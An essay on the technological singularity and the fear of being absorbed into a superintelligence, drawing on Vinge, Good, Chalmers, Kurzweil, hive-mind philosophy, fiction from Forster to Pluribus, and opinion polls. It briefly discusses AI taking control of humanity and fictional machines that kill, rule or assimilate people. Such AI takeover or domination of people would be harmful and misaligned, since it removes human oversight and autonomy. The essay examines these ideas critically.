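# The technological singularity and the fear of being absorbed into a superintelligent system

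## What is the singularity, and what would it mean to be absorbed?

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point after which artificial intelligence (AI) beyond human ability changes human affairs so much that earlier expectations no longer hold. Most accounts of it involve a superintelligence, an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly every field. The familiar fears are that a superintelligence would kill people or rule them. The fear of absorption is that people would become parts of the system, and that eventually there would be no separate people left, or none whose own decisions counted for anything. This could happen without anyone dying or giving orders.

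The ideas of the singularity and of absorption have largely separate histories. The singularity came out of mathematics and computing. The idea that people might join into something larger came from religion, biology and cybernetics, and most of the writers who developed it hoped it would happen.

### The word and the mechanism

The word "singularity" entered the subject through *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, Ulam's (1958) obituary of his friend and fellow mathematician. Ulam recalled a conversation between them about the accelerating progress of technology, which seemed to approach "some essential singularity in the history of the race" beyond which human affairs as people knew them could not continue. In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving normally, for instance where its value goes to infinity, and the image suits a curve of progress that keeps steepening.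 Later writers often credit the remark to von Neumann, but the sentence is Ulam's summary, and he does not report which of them chose the word. The passage does not mention thinking machines.

*AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early arguments, quotes Alan Turing in 1951 expecting machines to outstrip human powers soon after they began to think, and at some stage to take control. It also traces the idea of an "intelligence explosion", which the statistician I. J. Good made famous in 1965, to a paper he wrote in 1959. Good's 1965 paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better one, which could do the same again, and so on. Good concluded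 that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough" to tell them how to keep it under control. Quotations of the passage often omit that condition. organism.earth's collection of quotations from Good omits it, but includes his forecast that the machine would more probably than not arrive within the twentieth century and transform society in an unimaginable way. The date was wrong, but the idea of an intelligence explosion has lasted.

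Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, used the word "singularity" for the creation of superhuman intelligence, first in a 1983 magazine column and then in an essay for a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center co-sponsored. In that essay, *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted superhuman intelligence within thirty years and said he would be surprised to see it before 2005 or after 2030. He argued that animals adapt about as fast as natural selection allows, whereas people can run "what if" experiments in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. A machine that ran those experiments faster still would open a gap like the one between people and animals. He chose the word "singularity" because the event is "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He did not think that governments could prevent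 it, because the advantages of automation are so great that a country which banned it would hand them to someone else.

Vinge listed four ways superhuman intelligence might come about. Computers might "wake up". Large networks might wake up together with their users. The interface between a person and a computer might become so intimate that the user counts as superhumanly intelligent. Or biologists might improve the human intellect directly. In all but the first case, people are part of what becomes superhuman, so the possibility of joining a superhuman intelligence was already in the essay that made the singularity well known.

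### Three meanings of one word

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher Chalmers (2010) reports that the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky distinguishes three schools of thought: the "event horizon" school, associated with Vinge; the "accelerating change" school, associated with the inventor Ray Kurzweil; and the "intelligence explosion" school, associated with Good.

The event horizon claim is that nobody can foresee what happens past a certain point, just as nobody outside a black hole can see past the boundary around it. Accelerating change is a claim about the pace of technology in general, including AI. An intelligence explosion is a claim about a specific cause, AI systems that design better AI systems. These claims are independent. Technology could accelerate for a century without any machine that designs its own successor. An intelligence explosion could have a fairly predictable outcome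 if the builders managed to set the machine's aims in advance. The future could also be unpredictable for reasons unrelated to AI. Chalmers uses "singularity" only for the intelligence explosion. He sets aside the loose use of the word for any rapid and unpredictable change, as well as a very strict use in which speed and intelligence become infinite within a finite time, which known physics rules out.

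Kurzweil mixes the meanings of "singularity." In an interview with tompeters.com, he explains the word as a metaphor from physics for an event that is hard to see beyond. He then describes what lies beyond it, saying that human intelligence will be amplified by merging with non-biological intelligence.

If nothing after the singularity is foreseeable, then absorption is not foreseeable either. Unpredictability shows at most that absorption cannot be ruled out, which is equally true of every other outcome, including pleasant ones. A reason to fear absorption in particular has to come from the goals a self-improving system would have, what brains and machines can physically do together, or habits that people are already forming.

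### Where the idea of joining came in

Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a French Jesuit and palaeontologist, gave the idea its best-known religious form. In *The Phenomenon of Man*, published in 1955 after his death, he described a "noosphere", a layer of thought that surrounds the Earth much as the biosphere is a layer of life. He expected this layer to draw together as people multiplied and communicated, and eventually to converge on what he called the Omega Point. Teilhard denied that persons would vanish in the process. He held that union differentiates its members, just as the cells of a body take on distinct forms and tasks because they belong to it. But the comparison also supports the fear of absorption, because liver cells and nerve cells differ from each other without directing their own lives.

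The Soviet-born physicist and computer scientist Valentin Turchin replaced the theology with a theory of control. In *The Phenomenon of Science* (1977), he described a "metasystem transition", in which several systems of the same kind come under the control of a new system, which forms a higher level of organisation, as when single cells gave rise to many-celled animals. Turchin thought that human beings might go through such a transition too, perhaps by direct links between their nervous systems. He defined the new level by its control over the systems below it, and his definition does not require them to share feelings.

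Gregory Stock, a biophysicist, held in *Metaman: The Merging of Humans and Machines into a Global Superorganism* (1993) that humanity, together with its technology, trade and communications, already forms a larger being. Writers on the "global brain" make a related claim, treating the network of people and computers as something like a nervous system for the planet. If Stock is right, everyone is already part of something larger, and most people would notice no difference on being told so. Being a part therefore cannot by itself be what people are afraid of.

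Kurzweil places the merger in individual minds rather than across the planet. *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) divides the history of the universe into six epochs. The fifth is "The Merger of Human Technology with Human Intelligence", and in the sixth the universe wakes up. His article *Reinventing humanity* describes the singularity as a period when people combine their brain power, including the "personality quirks" that make them human, with the power of their computers. Daniel Smith, a blogger for *The Times of Israel*, quotes the definitions in two of Kurzweil's books. The 2005 book describes an expansion of human intelligence "by a factor of trillions" through merger. *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) predicts that by 2045 minds will be "freed from the enclosure of our skulls" and run on a material millions of times faster than biological tissue.

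Kurzweil always describes this as an expansion of the person's own mind, but the numbers do not establish that. According to a summary of a chapter reprinted from Kurzweil (2005), most "human" intelligence will become non-biological. If the expansion really is by a factor of trillions, the brain that someone was born with will contribute almost nothing to the total. The result could be described as a person with an enormous machine added, or as a machine that has absorbed a person. Choosing between these descriptions would require knowing which part makes the decisions and whether the resulting mind is still that person's.

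Vinge sees the difficulty but does not resolve it. Late in his essay, he discusses "strong superhumanity", meaning minds that differ from human minds in kind, not just in speed. He expects such minds to communicate at far higher bandwidth than speech or writing allows, and he asks what happens when "pieces of ego can be copied and merged" and a self-awareness can grow or shrink to fit the problem. He writes about pieces of ego, not whole people, and describes what superhuman entities could do without predicting that one of them would absorb humanity. But he also hopes that people might become their own successors, in which case all this would apply to former humans.

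Vinge's view of the prospect is mixed. It fits an old dream of a place "where we can truly know one another", but it also resembles the worst case he described earlier in the essay. There he suggested that physical extinction "may not be the scariest possibility" and imagined human-level minds working as components of larger ones, some of them doing only signal processing. He thought these minds might not be flesh-and-blood humans, but might be the nearest thing to humans left. He also conceded that an Internet that woke up along with all mankind could look like a nightmare. He proposed that ordinary ideas of good and evil presuppose isolated minds with narrow channels between them, and would not fit the new era. He may be right, but people who have to decide whether to enter such an era can only judge it by the values they already hold.

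### Four outcomes for people

Chalmers asks what place people would have in a world with AI more capable than humans, and finds four options: extinction, isolation, inferiority and integration.

Isolation means that people go on living with little or no contact with the superior systems, perhaps because one side inhabits a virtual world. Chalmers compares this to cultural and technological isolationism and expects many people to find it unattractive. Inferiority means that people share a world with the systems and interact with them, but rank below them. He suspects that this may be unworkable because the machines would almost certainly operate enormously faster than people. He thinks it would in any case threaten the significance of human lives, though it might be more bearable if the systems valued human happiness above everything. He would much prefer people and machines to be peers.

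The remaining option is integration, by which Chalmers means that "we become superintelligent systems ourselves". We could do this by enhancing our brains, or by mind uploading, which means copying or gradually transferring a person's mind to a computer, and then enhancing the uploaded mind. He thinks that in the long run, people who want to match the machines' speed and capacity will probably have to give up their biological core entirely.

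Absorption is a way in which integration can fail or inferiority can deepen, rather than a separate fifth option. Chalmers describes integrated people as many superintelligent individuals, each on a level with the machines, and nothing in his description requires them to fuse with one another or with a central system. This is merger as its supporters intend it, a joining of human and machine minds that people choose and survive. Absorption happens if the minds join and the people do not survive as separate minds. For the individual, that outcome is close to extinction, even though no body need die and memories may persist. Absorption can also grow out of inferiority. People might keep their own minds but rely so completely on systems that outclass them that nothing they decide for themselves matters any more.

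### What a person would lose

Absorption is a general term for these cases, in which people become part of a larger system and lose their separate experience, control over their own decisions or their separate standing.

People have separate experience when each person's pains, sights and thoughts are theirs alone. This separateness would end if several streams of consciousness became one. A person makes their own decisions when the decisions come from their own beliefs and aims and actually determine what happens. A being has separate moral and legal standing when it counts for its own sake, can have claims against the group, and can object when the group proposes to use it up.

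Each loss can occur without the others. Two people might share every sensation and still disagree about what to do, and someone with a wholly private inner life might have no important decisions left to make. Slavery shows that people can lose their standing and control over their decisions while keeping their own experience. *In Defence of the Hivemind Society*, by Danaher and Petersen, argues that part of the tragedy of slavery is that slaves keep their sense of individuality without their freedom. But slavery is a form of rule, in which a master overrides what the slave has decided. Someone absorbed through dependence has stopped reaching conclusions apart from the system, so there is nothing to override. They routinely adopt the system's conclusions, and this might feel to them like agreement.

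### Two scales of unity

Danaher and Petersen also offer the best available measure of how far the minds in a group have united. They distinguish two ways minds can unite, each of which comes in degrees.

Rational unity is the extent to which several minds share beliefs, aims and decisions, so that the group behaves as one rational agent. Experiential unity, also called phenomenological unity, is the extent to which several minds share the same conscious experience, so that in some sense they see or feel the same thing. A group's degree of either kind of unity depends on how much its members share and for how long.

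A married couple can rank fairly high on the rational scale, since partners often maintain joint plans and beliefs for years. Danaher and Petersen point out that occasional conflict does not destroy this unity, because a single person also has conflicting desires. The couple ranks near zero on the experiential scale because each partner has a separate experience, even when they watch the same sunset. Conjoined twins rank slightly higher because some of them share limbs and bodily functions, but the nineteenth-century brothers Chang and Eng Bunker seem to have had very different personalities.

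A company has goals, keeps records and makes decisions that may not be those of any one employee, and it can outlive its founders. Its rational unity is real but shallow. Danaher and Petersen note that such unity is often tenuous and temporary in large groups, and that it is often hard to believe that a whole nation is a single agent. A company has little or no experiential unity. Its employees also have lives outside the company and can resign.

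The far corner, high on both scales, belongs to the Borg, the collective in *Star Trek* that assimilates whole species.

A person who relies on an AI assistant is harder to classify, and Danaher and Petersen do not discuss the case. The two lack experiential unity, because even if the assistant had experiences, which is doubtful, its user would not share them. But their rational unity could become high. If someone asks the assistant which news to believe, whom to hire and how to answer a friend, and nearly always accepts the reply, that person's beliefs and plans will match the assistant's output more closely than most spouses' beliefs and plans match each other. If millions of people consult the same assistant, their beliefs and plans may also come to match, even if they have never spoken to one another.

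The scale measures how much two parties share, but not whose view prevailed. A couple who argue things through and a couple in which one partner always yields may be equally unified, though in the second couple one partner has stopped deciding. Judging absorption through dependence therefore requires knowing not only whether the user and assistant agree, but also what happens when they would have disagreed and whether the user could still discover the disagreement.

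The scales also help with the term "hive mind", which people use in two senses. In the broad sense, a hive mind exists whenever individual agents together form a further agent of some moral significance. The couple and the company both qualify, and people don't generally fear them. In the strict sense, the members have dissolved into the collective. They no longer have moral value of their own and cannot be recovered as separate beings. Danaher and Petersen doubt that there is a sharp line between the two, and on their scales there is none. The difference can still matter even if it is gradual, like the one between dusk and night. Recovery seems the natural test, since a member who can leave and still be someone in particular has not been absorbed in the strict sense, however close the union was.

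### What the fear assumes

Set out as an argument, the fear of absorption needs something like the following steps.

1. AI will come to exceed human ability by a wide margin, probably by improving itself.
2. A system of that kind will have some reason to take people in, or people will have some reason to go in.
3. Minds can join with machines or with each other so closely that the boundaries between them disappear, or else people can lose control of their decisions while their minds stay separate.
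4. The people who go in do not survive as themselves, or they survive without their own decisions or their separate standing.
5. What they lose is worth more than what they gain.

Some versions of the fear are much more plausible than others, depending on which version of each step they require. The strict hive mind requires the demanding version of nearly every step, so it is less probable than the least likely of them. Absorption through dependence requires only an AI good and convenient enough that people stop checking it. The AI need not be superintelligent, and no one has to connect their brain to anything. People would clearly survive this kind of absorption, so the objection to it can only concern what happens to their decisions and their standing.

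The last step, unlike the others, is a judgement of value, which no discovery about machines or brains could settle alone. Someone might accept all the other steps and still hold, as Danaher and Petersen are prepared to, that the joined life could be worth choosing.

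## How has fiction imagined absorption?

Novelists and screenwriters have been filling in the steps of that argument for more than a century. They have to decide details that an argument can leave open: what absorbs people, what they lose, whether they consent, and whether anyone can get out. The table compares ten works on these four points and reveals several endings.

| Work | What does the absorbing | What people lose | Do they choose it? | Can anyone leave? |
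|---|---|---|---|---|
| E. M. Forster, "The Machine Stops" (1909) | An automated system that meets every need | Their own decisions, and the ability to live without the system | Earlier generations did, little by little | Rarely; some exiles survive outside |
| Arthur C. Clarke, *Childhood's End* (1953) | The Overmind, a vast alien mind | The children's separate minds; the adults' future | No | No |
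| Isaac Asimov, "The Last Question" (1956) | A computer | Separate identity | Apparently | Nobody tries |
| *Doctor Who*, the Cybermen (from 1966) | A people who have replaced their bodies with machinery | Body and emotion | The first Cybermen did; their victims do not | Rarely |
| Harlan Ellison, "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" (1967) | A computer that hates humanity | Freedom and control of their bodies | No | Only by dying |
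| Greg Bear, *Blood Music* (1985) | Intelligent cells from a laboratory | Their bodies and much of their separateness | Mostly not | Not to their old lives |
| *Star Trek*, the Borg (from 1989) | A collective of living beings with implants | Their own thoughts and decisions | No | Yes, with outside help |
| *Neon Genesis Evangelion* (1995 to 1997) | A ritual that dissolves the barriers between souls | Bodies and separate minds | One boy decides for everyone | Yes, if they want to |
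| *The Matrix* (1999) | Machines that farm people for energy | Freedom, and knowledge of where they are | No, though one man asks to go back | Yes, with outside help |
| *Pluribus* (from 2025) | An alien virus | Separate minds | Almost nobody does | Unknown |

### AI as killer and captor

Three of the ten works have an AI at their centre, and in two of them it absorbs nobody. In Ellison's story, war computers in the United States, the Soviet Union and China link up and become a single conscious machine, AM. It kills everyone on Earth except four men and a woman, whom it keeps alive underground and tortures for 109 years. AM reshapes their bodies and tampers with some of their minds, but it never makes them part of itself. Because it hates them, it needs them to stay separate enough to suffer. At the end the narrator, Ted, helps to kill the other four so that AM can no longer hurt them, and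 AM turns him into a soft, mouthless creature that still has his mind but cannot kill itself.

In *The Matrix*, machines have won a war against humanity and keep people in pods as a source of power, while a simulation of the year 1999 occupies their minds. The people in the simulation have jobs, friends and secrets. They don't know where they are, but the few whom rebels wake up are recognisably the same people afterwards. One of them, Cypher, finds the real world so bleak that he betrays his friends in return for a comfortable life back inside. He wants no memory of having left, but he shows no wish to share a mind with anyone.

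The best-known AI stories outside the table are also mostly about machines that kill or rule people. The artificial workers of Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), the source of the word "robot", kill every human but one. The defence computer in D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966) takes command of the world. In *The Terminator* (1984), a military AI tries to exterminate people. Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (1947) comes closer to absorption, because its robots protect people so thoroughly that nobody has anything left to do. But the robots enforce this protection and operate on the brains of people who stay unhappy, so they still rule people.

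### What absorbs people instead

In most of the other stories, the absorber is alive or was once alive. The Cybermen and the Borg are the closest to machines that absorb people, but neither is an AI that someone built.

Kit Pedler, a medical researcher, and the scriptwriter Gerry Davis created the Cybermen for "The Tenth Planet", a 1966 *Doctor Who* serial. The Cybermen are people from another planet who replaced their failing bodies piece by piece and removed their emotions, which they saw as a weakness. They offer humans the same treatment as if it were medical help. In that first story individual Cybermen still have names, so the treatment destroys feeling more than individuality. In a 2006 episode, "The Age of Steel", the Doctor switches off the devices that suppress the Cybermen's emotions, and they die of horror at what they have become.

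When *Star Trek*'s Borg first appeared in 1989, they wanted the starship's technology and took little interest in its crew. Capturing people became central a year later, when they seized Captain Picard and made him their spokesman. By the 1996 film *First Contact*, they were announcing that they would add other species' "biological and technological distinctiveness" to their own. Danaher and Petersen argue that the Borg are terrifying because *Star Trek* treats the individual as the unit of moral concern, and the Borg make people part of a collective instead of simply killing them.

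Yet Picard comes back, and so do others. In a 1997 storyline in *Star Trek: Voyager*, the crew cuts a drone called Seven of Nine off from the collective, and at first she demands to return. Since drones can recover, even the Borg, fiction's standard example, are not quite a hive mind in the strict sense. Seven's case also complicates the question of choice, because the Borg took her as a child and the crew removed her against her will.

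Asimov's is the only AI in the table that absorbs people, and they seem content to be absorbed. Bear's cells are a borderline case, because a scientist made them and they can think. So the ten works support the idea that fiction has mostly kept the fear of AI apart from the fear of absorption. But the sample is small and was picked for its bearing on absorption, so it cannot show how common this separation is in fiction at large. Exceptions are easy to find. In *Star Trek: The Motion Picture* (1979), an old space probe that has become a thinking machine digitises whatever it meets, including people, and at the end a human officer chooses to merge with it. In the film *Ghost in the Shell* (1995), an AI proposes a merger to a cyborg security officer, who accepts. In the *Matrix* sequels of 2003, a rogue program called Smith copies himself over other people until almost everyone in the simulation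 is Smith.

Smith is the clearest counterexample, because his victims do not agree to the merger. People eventually consent to the other two mergers, and seem to in Asimov's as well. These examples support a narrower claim, that a frightening AI in fiction usually kills people or keeps them captive, while an AI that joins with people has often been invited.

The most likely explanation is that the two kinds of plot have different origins. Stories about AI grew out of older stories about servants and creations that turn on their makers, and a revolt can end in slaughter or a change of masters, but it can hardly end with the two sides merging. Stories about absorption drew on insects, parasites and possession. H. G. Wells described a hive-like society in *The First Men in the Moon* (1901). In Robert Heinlein's *The Puppet Masters* (1951), slugs from space ride on human bodies and control them,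 and in the film *Invasion of the Body Snatchers* (1956), calm duplicates grown in pods replace the people of a small town. The Borg also began with insects. Maurice Hurley, who wrote their first episode, wanted an insect-like species but settled for people with machinery attached because insects would have cost too much.

Today's fear of absorption by a superintelligence combines the two traditions, taking the AI from one and what happens to people from the other. The Cybermen and the Borg made the combination easy to picture, since they look like machines and behave like a hive. But these fictional examples are not evidence that a real AI would want to absorb anyone.

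### Joining as fulfilment

Asimov's "The Last Question" starts in 2061 with two technicians who ask a computer whether anyone could ever reverse entropy, the running-down of the universe. The computer lacks the data to answer. Over trillions of years, people ask its successors the same question as they spread through the galaxies, leave their bodies behind and come to think as a single mind. As the last stars die, they fuse with the final computer, AC, one at a time, and each loses its identity "in a manner that was somehow not a loss but a gain". AC eventually works out the answer, has nobody left to tell, and demonstrates it by starting a new universe.

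Asimov writes "somehow" but doesn't describe what any of these people gain, and nobody remains who could report on it. They also have no alternative, since anyone who stays out will die with the last star. Merging looks far better compared with the end of the universe than with an ordinary life of friends and work, which is what people would be giving up if the offer came sooner.

In Clarke's *Childhood's End*, the children gain from absorption and their parents bear the loss. Aliens known as the Overlords end war and poverty, then wait. Eventually children develop strange powers, lose interest in their parents and merge into one mind, which leaves to join the Overmind and consumes the Earth as it goes. The Overlords serve the Overmind but can never join it, and they envy those who can. The adults have no more children, and many kill themselves. An Overlord tells the last man alive that the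 changed children have no more identity than the cells in his own body. Teilhard used a similar comparison as reassurance, but in Clarke's novel it is both bleak and grand. No child ever says whether the change was welcome. The first edition included a note that the opinions in the book were not the author's.

In Greg Bear's *Blood Music*, which began as a 1983 short story, the biotechnologist Vergil Ulam turns his own white blood cells into tiny thinking computers. When his employer orders him to destroy them, he injects them into himself. They improve his health, slowly discover that the body around them belongs to an intelligent being, and spread until they have dissolved most of the people of North America into a continuous living mass. The cells bear no ill will, and they preserve the people they dissolve, with their memories and personalities, as patterns inside the mass. A reader can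 reasonably see the ending as a plague or a kind of heaven, depending on whether a preserved pattern counts as the person. Vinge's essay on the singularity cites Bear's story as a picture of the great changes arriving within hours.

The animated series *Neon Genesis Evangelion*, directed by Hideaki Anno, explores why someone might want to be absorbed. A secret committee plans to dissolve the barrier between individual selves so that nobody is ever lonely or misunderstood again. In the concluding 1997 film, *The End of Evangelion*, the plan works, and bodies all over the world collapse into liquid. The outcome then depends on Shinji, a miserable teenage boy with good reason to welcome the change. After experiencing the joined world, he rejects it because, without separate people, there is no one else who could love him. He chooses to be separate again, accepting that other people will hurt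 him. Anyone who can still imagine themselves as a separate person may also return, though only one other person is with him when the film ends.

Vinge imagined a friendlier group mind in his novel *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992), published a year before his essay. The Tines are dog-like animals that think together in packs of four or more by exchanging sounds, and each pack is one person. A pack can gain or lose members and usually keep its personality. This seems harmless largely because a single Tine is not much of a person on its own, so it has less to lose by joining a group mind than a human would.

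### *Pluribus* and the AI reading

Vince Gilligan's television series *Pluribus*, which Apple (2025) scheduled to premiere on 7 November 2025, belongs to the tradition of stories in which absorption spreads by infection. Astronomers pick up a radio signal that encodes an RNA sequence, researchers build it, and the resulting virus links nearly everyone on Earth into one contented mind. The change kills more than 886 million people. Thirteen people are immune, including Carol Sturka (Rhea Seehorn), a discontented novelist whose wife is among the dead.

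Danaher and Petersen ask readers to imagine a politer Borg that visits Earth and offers each person the choice of merging. *Pluribus* comes close to depicting that offer. The Others, as the joined people are known, refuse to kill, do not seem able to lie, and bring Carol whatever she asks for, including an atomic bomb. They need her stem cells to convert her, and they will not take them from her body without consent. Carol refuses, but she had eggs frozen years earlier, and the Others start working with those instead. She meant her refusal as a decision about her life, but they treat it as a limit on one medical procedure. Kusimayu, an immune teenager in Peru, joins willingly, so the series also shows what agreement would look like.

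Gilligan doubts that a link between minds would produce harmony by itself. In Esquire Singapore's interview *Vince Gilligan Talks About His Four-Season Plan for Pluribus* (2026), he suggests that if everyone were suddenly telepathic, "the world would end within a half hour", because people would kill each other. The writers therefore added love and contentment. He isn't sure whether the virus adds love or just lets people concentrate on the good. Either way, the virus both joins minds and changes what they want, and a viewer can easily confuse the two effects. Shared experience without the change in desires might produce something much more quarrelsome than the Others, and perhaps less sinister.

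The Others know everything, answer at once and are desperate to please, and many viewers saw them as a picture of AI. *Apple TV's Sci-fi Masterpiece Finally Starts Filming Season 2*, an article on ComicBook.com, calls the collective an "uncomfortable analog to artificial intelligence". Looper's *A Writer For Apple TV's Pluribus Has Already Accepted Defeat* points to a scene in which Carol sarcastically asks for a hand grenade, receives a live one, and later gets an apology that could have come from a chatbot.

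The people who made the series did not plan this. In Esquire Singapore's *Was Pluribus About AI?* (2026), Gilligan says he came up with the story nearly ten years ago, before ChatGPT, and was not thinking specifically about AI, though he noticed a possible resonance when ChatGPT came out. Seehorn says in the same article that the question about AI surprised her during press interviews, but that she now understands it. Gilligan does dislike AI. The A.V. Club's *Vince Gilligan includes "This show was made by humans" disclaimer* reports on the line he and his fellow producers put in the credits. In Rolling Stone India's *‘I Was Nervous About Leaving the Heisenberg Universe’*, he says AI can wake him in a cold sweat at three in the morning, and then talks about companies that scrape human art and regurgitate it. This is a fear of being replaced, which is nearly the opposite of being absorbed,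 because a replaced writer is left outside the system.

The comparison with AI fits Carol's situation much better than that of the Others. The Others are billions of living people who share one another's memories, which a chatbot is not, even if it was trained on people's writing. Carol is more like a chatbot's user. Early on she insists on shopping for herself, but she finds the supermarket empty and has the Others restock all of it. When they later leave the city to get away from her, she lasts a little over a month alone before painting a message on the road that asks them to come back. GBH's *In Pluribus, isolation is the price of a frictionless life* (2025) treats loneliness as the central theme of the series. The virus has not touched Carol's mind, yet she can hardly eat, travel or have a conversation without the Others, which comes close to absorption through dependence. These scenes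 support Gerlsbeck Premet's view, in *The End of the ‘I’* (2026), that the series is far more about the contradictions of the present than about the future.

It is still unclear whether anyone can leave. The Others will not tell Carol if the change is reversible, and filming of the second season began only around the start of November 2026. The ComicBook.com article also raises the question of whether humanity would want Carol to reverse it.

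### What a plot needs

Writers have to hold an audience, which shapes how they depict absorption. A collective makes a poor villain because the hero has no individual to argue with. *Star Trek* first solved this by having Picard speak for the Borg, and in 1996 it gave them a queen, who can flirt, make threats and die. Absorption in fiction also tends to happen at a definite moment. The Borg take Picard from his own bridge, and the world of *Pluribus* changes while Carol is out for the evening. Forecasts can instead describe gradual absorption, which could go further before anyone thought to oppose it.

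The story also has to give its hero a chance. Gilligan explained that if one person stands against seven billion, a writer has to give her "a few more tools in her toolbox". So Carol's anger physically hurts the Others, and they love her in spite of it. If they were indifferent to her, he said, she "wouldn't last long". We shouldn't expect a real system to have a weakness that was written in to help the hero.

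The need for a witness may distort these stories more than any of this. Somebody has to stay outside to see what has happened, like Carol or Clarke's last man, and that person has usually just lost everyone they knew. The audience sees that loss directly but hears about the gain second-hand, from beings it has learned to distrust. This tilts the stories against joining, whatever joining would really be like, which is a reason not to treat their grimness as evidence that it would be bad.

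The oldest story in the table, Forster's "The Machine Stops", depends least on these devices. People live alone in underground cells, six-sided like a bee's, and the Machine brings them food, music, medicine and conversation by screen. No one captured them. The Machine has no apparent mind or purpose, and no living person understands the whole of it. Vashti, the main character, knows several thousand people but can hardly bear to visit her own son. Lecturers warn their audiences against first-hand ideas. When the recorded music develops faults, Vashti complains, but nothing changes, and after a while she hears the noise as part of the tune.

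Forster's "The Machine Stops" has both a rebel and a catastrophe. Vashti's son, Kuno, climbs to the surface without permission, and the Machine's repair apparatus drags him back. Later the Machine breaks down, and the people who depend on it die. A forecast could leave out both the rebel and the catastrophe. If Kuno had stayed in his room and the Machine had gone on working, there would have been no story to tell, but Vashti and everyone she knew would have been just as dependent on the Machine.

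## Do people fear absorption, and does fiction cause the fear?

Cave and Dihal (2019), in *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality*, surveyed 300 fictional and non-fictional works and sorted their portrayals of AI into four hopes, each paired with a fear. The hope of a much longer life goes with the fear of losing one's identity, which they call "inhumanity". The hope of a life without work goes with the fear of becoming redundant. People hope AI will satisfy their desires, but fear they will then have no use for one another. They also hope it will give them power over others, but fear it will turn on them.

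Immortality and inhumanity are the pair closest to absorption. They are paired because the same steps lead to both. Someone who wants to outlive their body could replace each part as it fails. Each replacement would lengthen their life but leave less of the original person. The Cybermen in *Doctor Who* originated this way.

But a person could become entirely mechanical and still be separate from everyone else, while the joined people in *Pluribus* have ordinary human bodies. None of the four pairs is specifically about absorption. This kind of catalogue also shows only what writers have imagined, and would look the same if few of their readers were worried.

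### A British survey of hopes and fears

In *Scary Robots*, Cave, Coughlan and Dihal (2019) turned the hopes and fears into eight one-sentence statements for a survey of 1,078 members of a UK online panel, and weighted the answers to match the population. People who had never heard of AI skipped the statements. The rest said whether they had come across each idea in the media or in conversation, how they felt about it and how likely they thought it was. They rated their feelings on a ten-point scale from concern to excitement, and the researchers counted scores of 1 to 3 as concerned and 8 to 10 as excited.

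| Statement (shortened) | Had heard it | Concerned | Excited | Thought it likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI makes daily life easier | 53% | 13% | 29% | 48% |
| AI medicine lets us live forever | 19% | 21% | 25% | 19% |
| AI becomes the perfect friend | 16% | 30% | 11% | 18% |
| AI strengthens our military | 30% | 34% | 17% | 42% |
| We rely too much on machines, which replace people in jobs, relationships and socialising | 55% | 51% | 8% | 35% |
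| We come to prefer AI to human company | 20% | 51% | 8% | 18% |
| Computers become more powerful than us | 44% | 45% | 7% | 30% |
| AI enhances our bodies until we are more machine than human | 13% | 38% | 8% | 12% |

Of the ideas in the survey, becoming more machine than human was the one the fewest people had heard of and the fewest thought likely. In every age group, under 10% expected it to affect them in their lifetime. Still, 38% found it worrying. The statement concerns bodies and does not mention minds joining, so the answers are better evidence of a fear of being turned into a machine, like the Cybermen, than of a fear of being absorbed into a collective mind, like the Borg.

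The statement about relying too much on machines is closer to absorption through dependence, and it worried half the respondents. But it also covers jobs, relationships and socialising, so it is unclear which of these the respondents had in mind. Cave and colleagues acknowledge that its wording overlapped with the statement about preferring AI to human company.

### Polls from 2025 and 2026

Pollsters have since asked Americans about human survival, control, jobs and decisions. None of these questions is about becoming part of an AI.

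The closest evidence comes from a poll of 2,545 US adults that ABC News, *The Washington Post* and Ipsos conducted on 9–13 October 2026. According to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 62% saw a high risk of people losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI, as did 67% of people under 50 and majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans. Only 33% saw a high risk of human extinction. These figures suggest that far more Americans worry about something very like absorption through dependence than about extinction, which dominates public argument about superintelligence.

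Respondents may have understood the question in a milder sense, though. In Cambridge Alumni Magazine's *Always on my mind*, Cave observes that we can always find our way with Google Maps but have forgotten how our ancestors did it by looking at the moss on trees. A driver who can't navigate without a phone has lost a skill but still chooses the destination. Some of the 62% may have been thinking of lost skills, and others of people no longer making their own choices. They were also judging a risk to people in general, while half of respondents in the same poll said that AI was good for them personally.

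Fear of losing other people is common too. In an August 2025 survey of 4,446 US adults, two-thirds worried that people would abandon human relationships for AI companions (Newsmax, *Reuters/Ipsos Poll*, 2025). Cave and Dihal call this the fear of alienation. Someone who withdraws from friends in favour of a chatbot may become easier to absorb, but could also remain independent of the chatbot's advice.

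About eight in ten respondents to an Associated Press-NORC poll said it was extremely or very important for the US government to ensure that AI stays under human control, according to Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). In a September 2026 YouGov survey of 2,051 adults, most worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people, but even more worried about people using the models to harm others, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026). When respondents had to choose in Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about autonomous AI agents. Mousicos (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, reports that over half of US voters oppose companies building superintelligence, though their reasons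 could range from concern for their jobs to concern for their survival.

The wording of a question can change the apparent size of a fear. In the September Quinnipiac University Poll, 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI "could potentially threaten human survival". That is more than double the 33% who saw a high risk of extinction two weeks later, but people can be concerned about something they think is unlikely. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters in May and June, 27% said that extinction because of AI was likely, according to *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026). Only 6% of the same voters named AI as one of their top two issues. If people can call extinction likely and still rank it below other political issues, a large percentage in a poll about absorption would not prove that many people were deeply worried about it.

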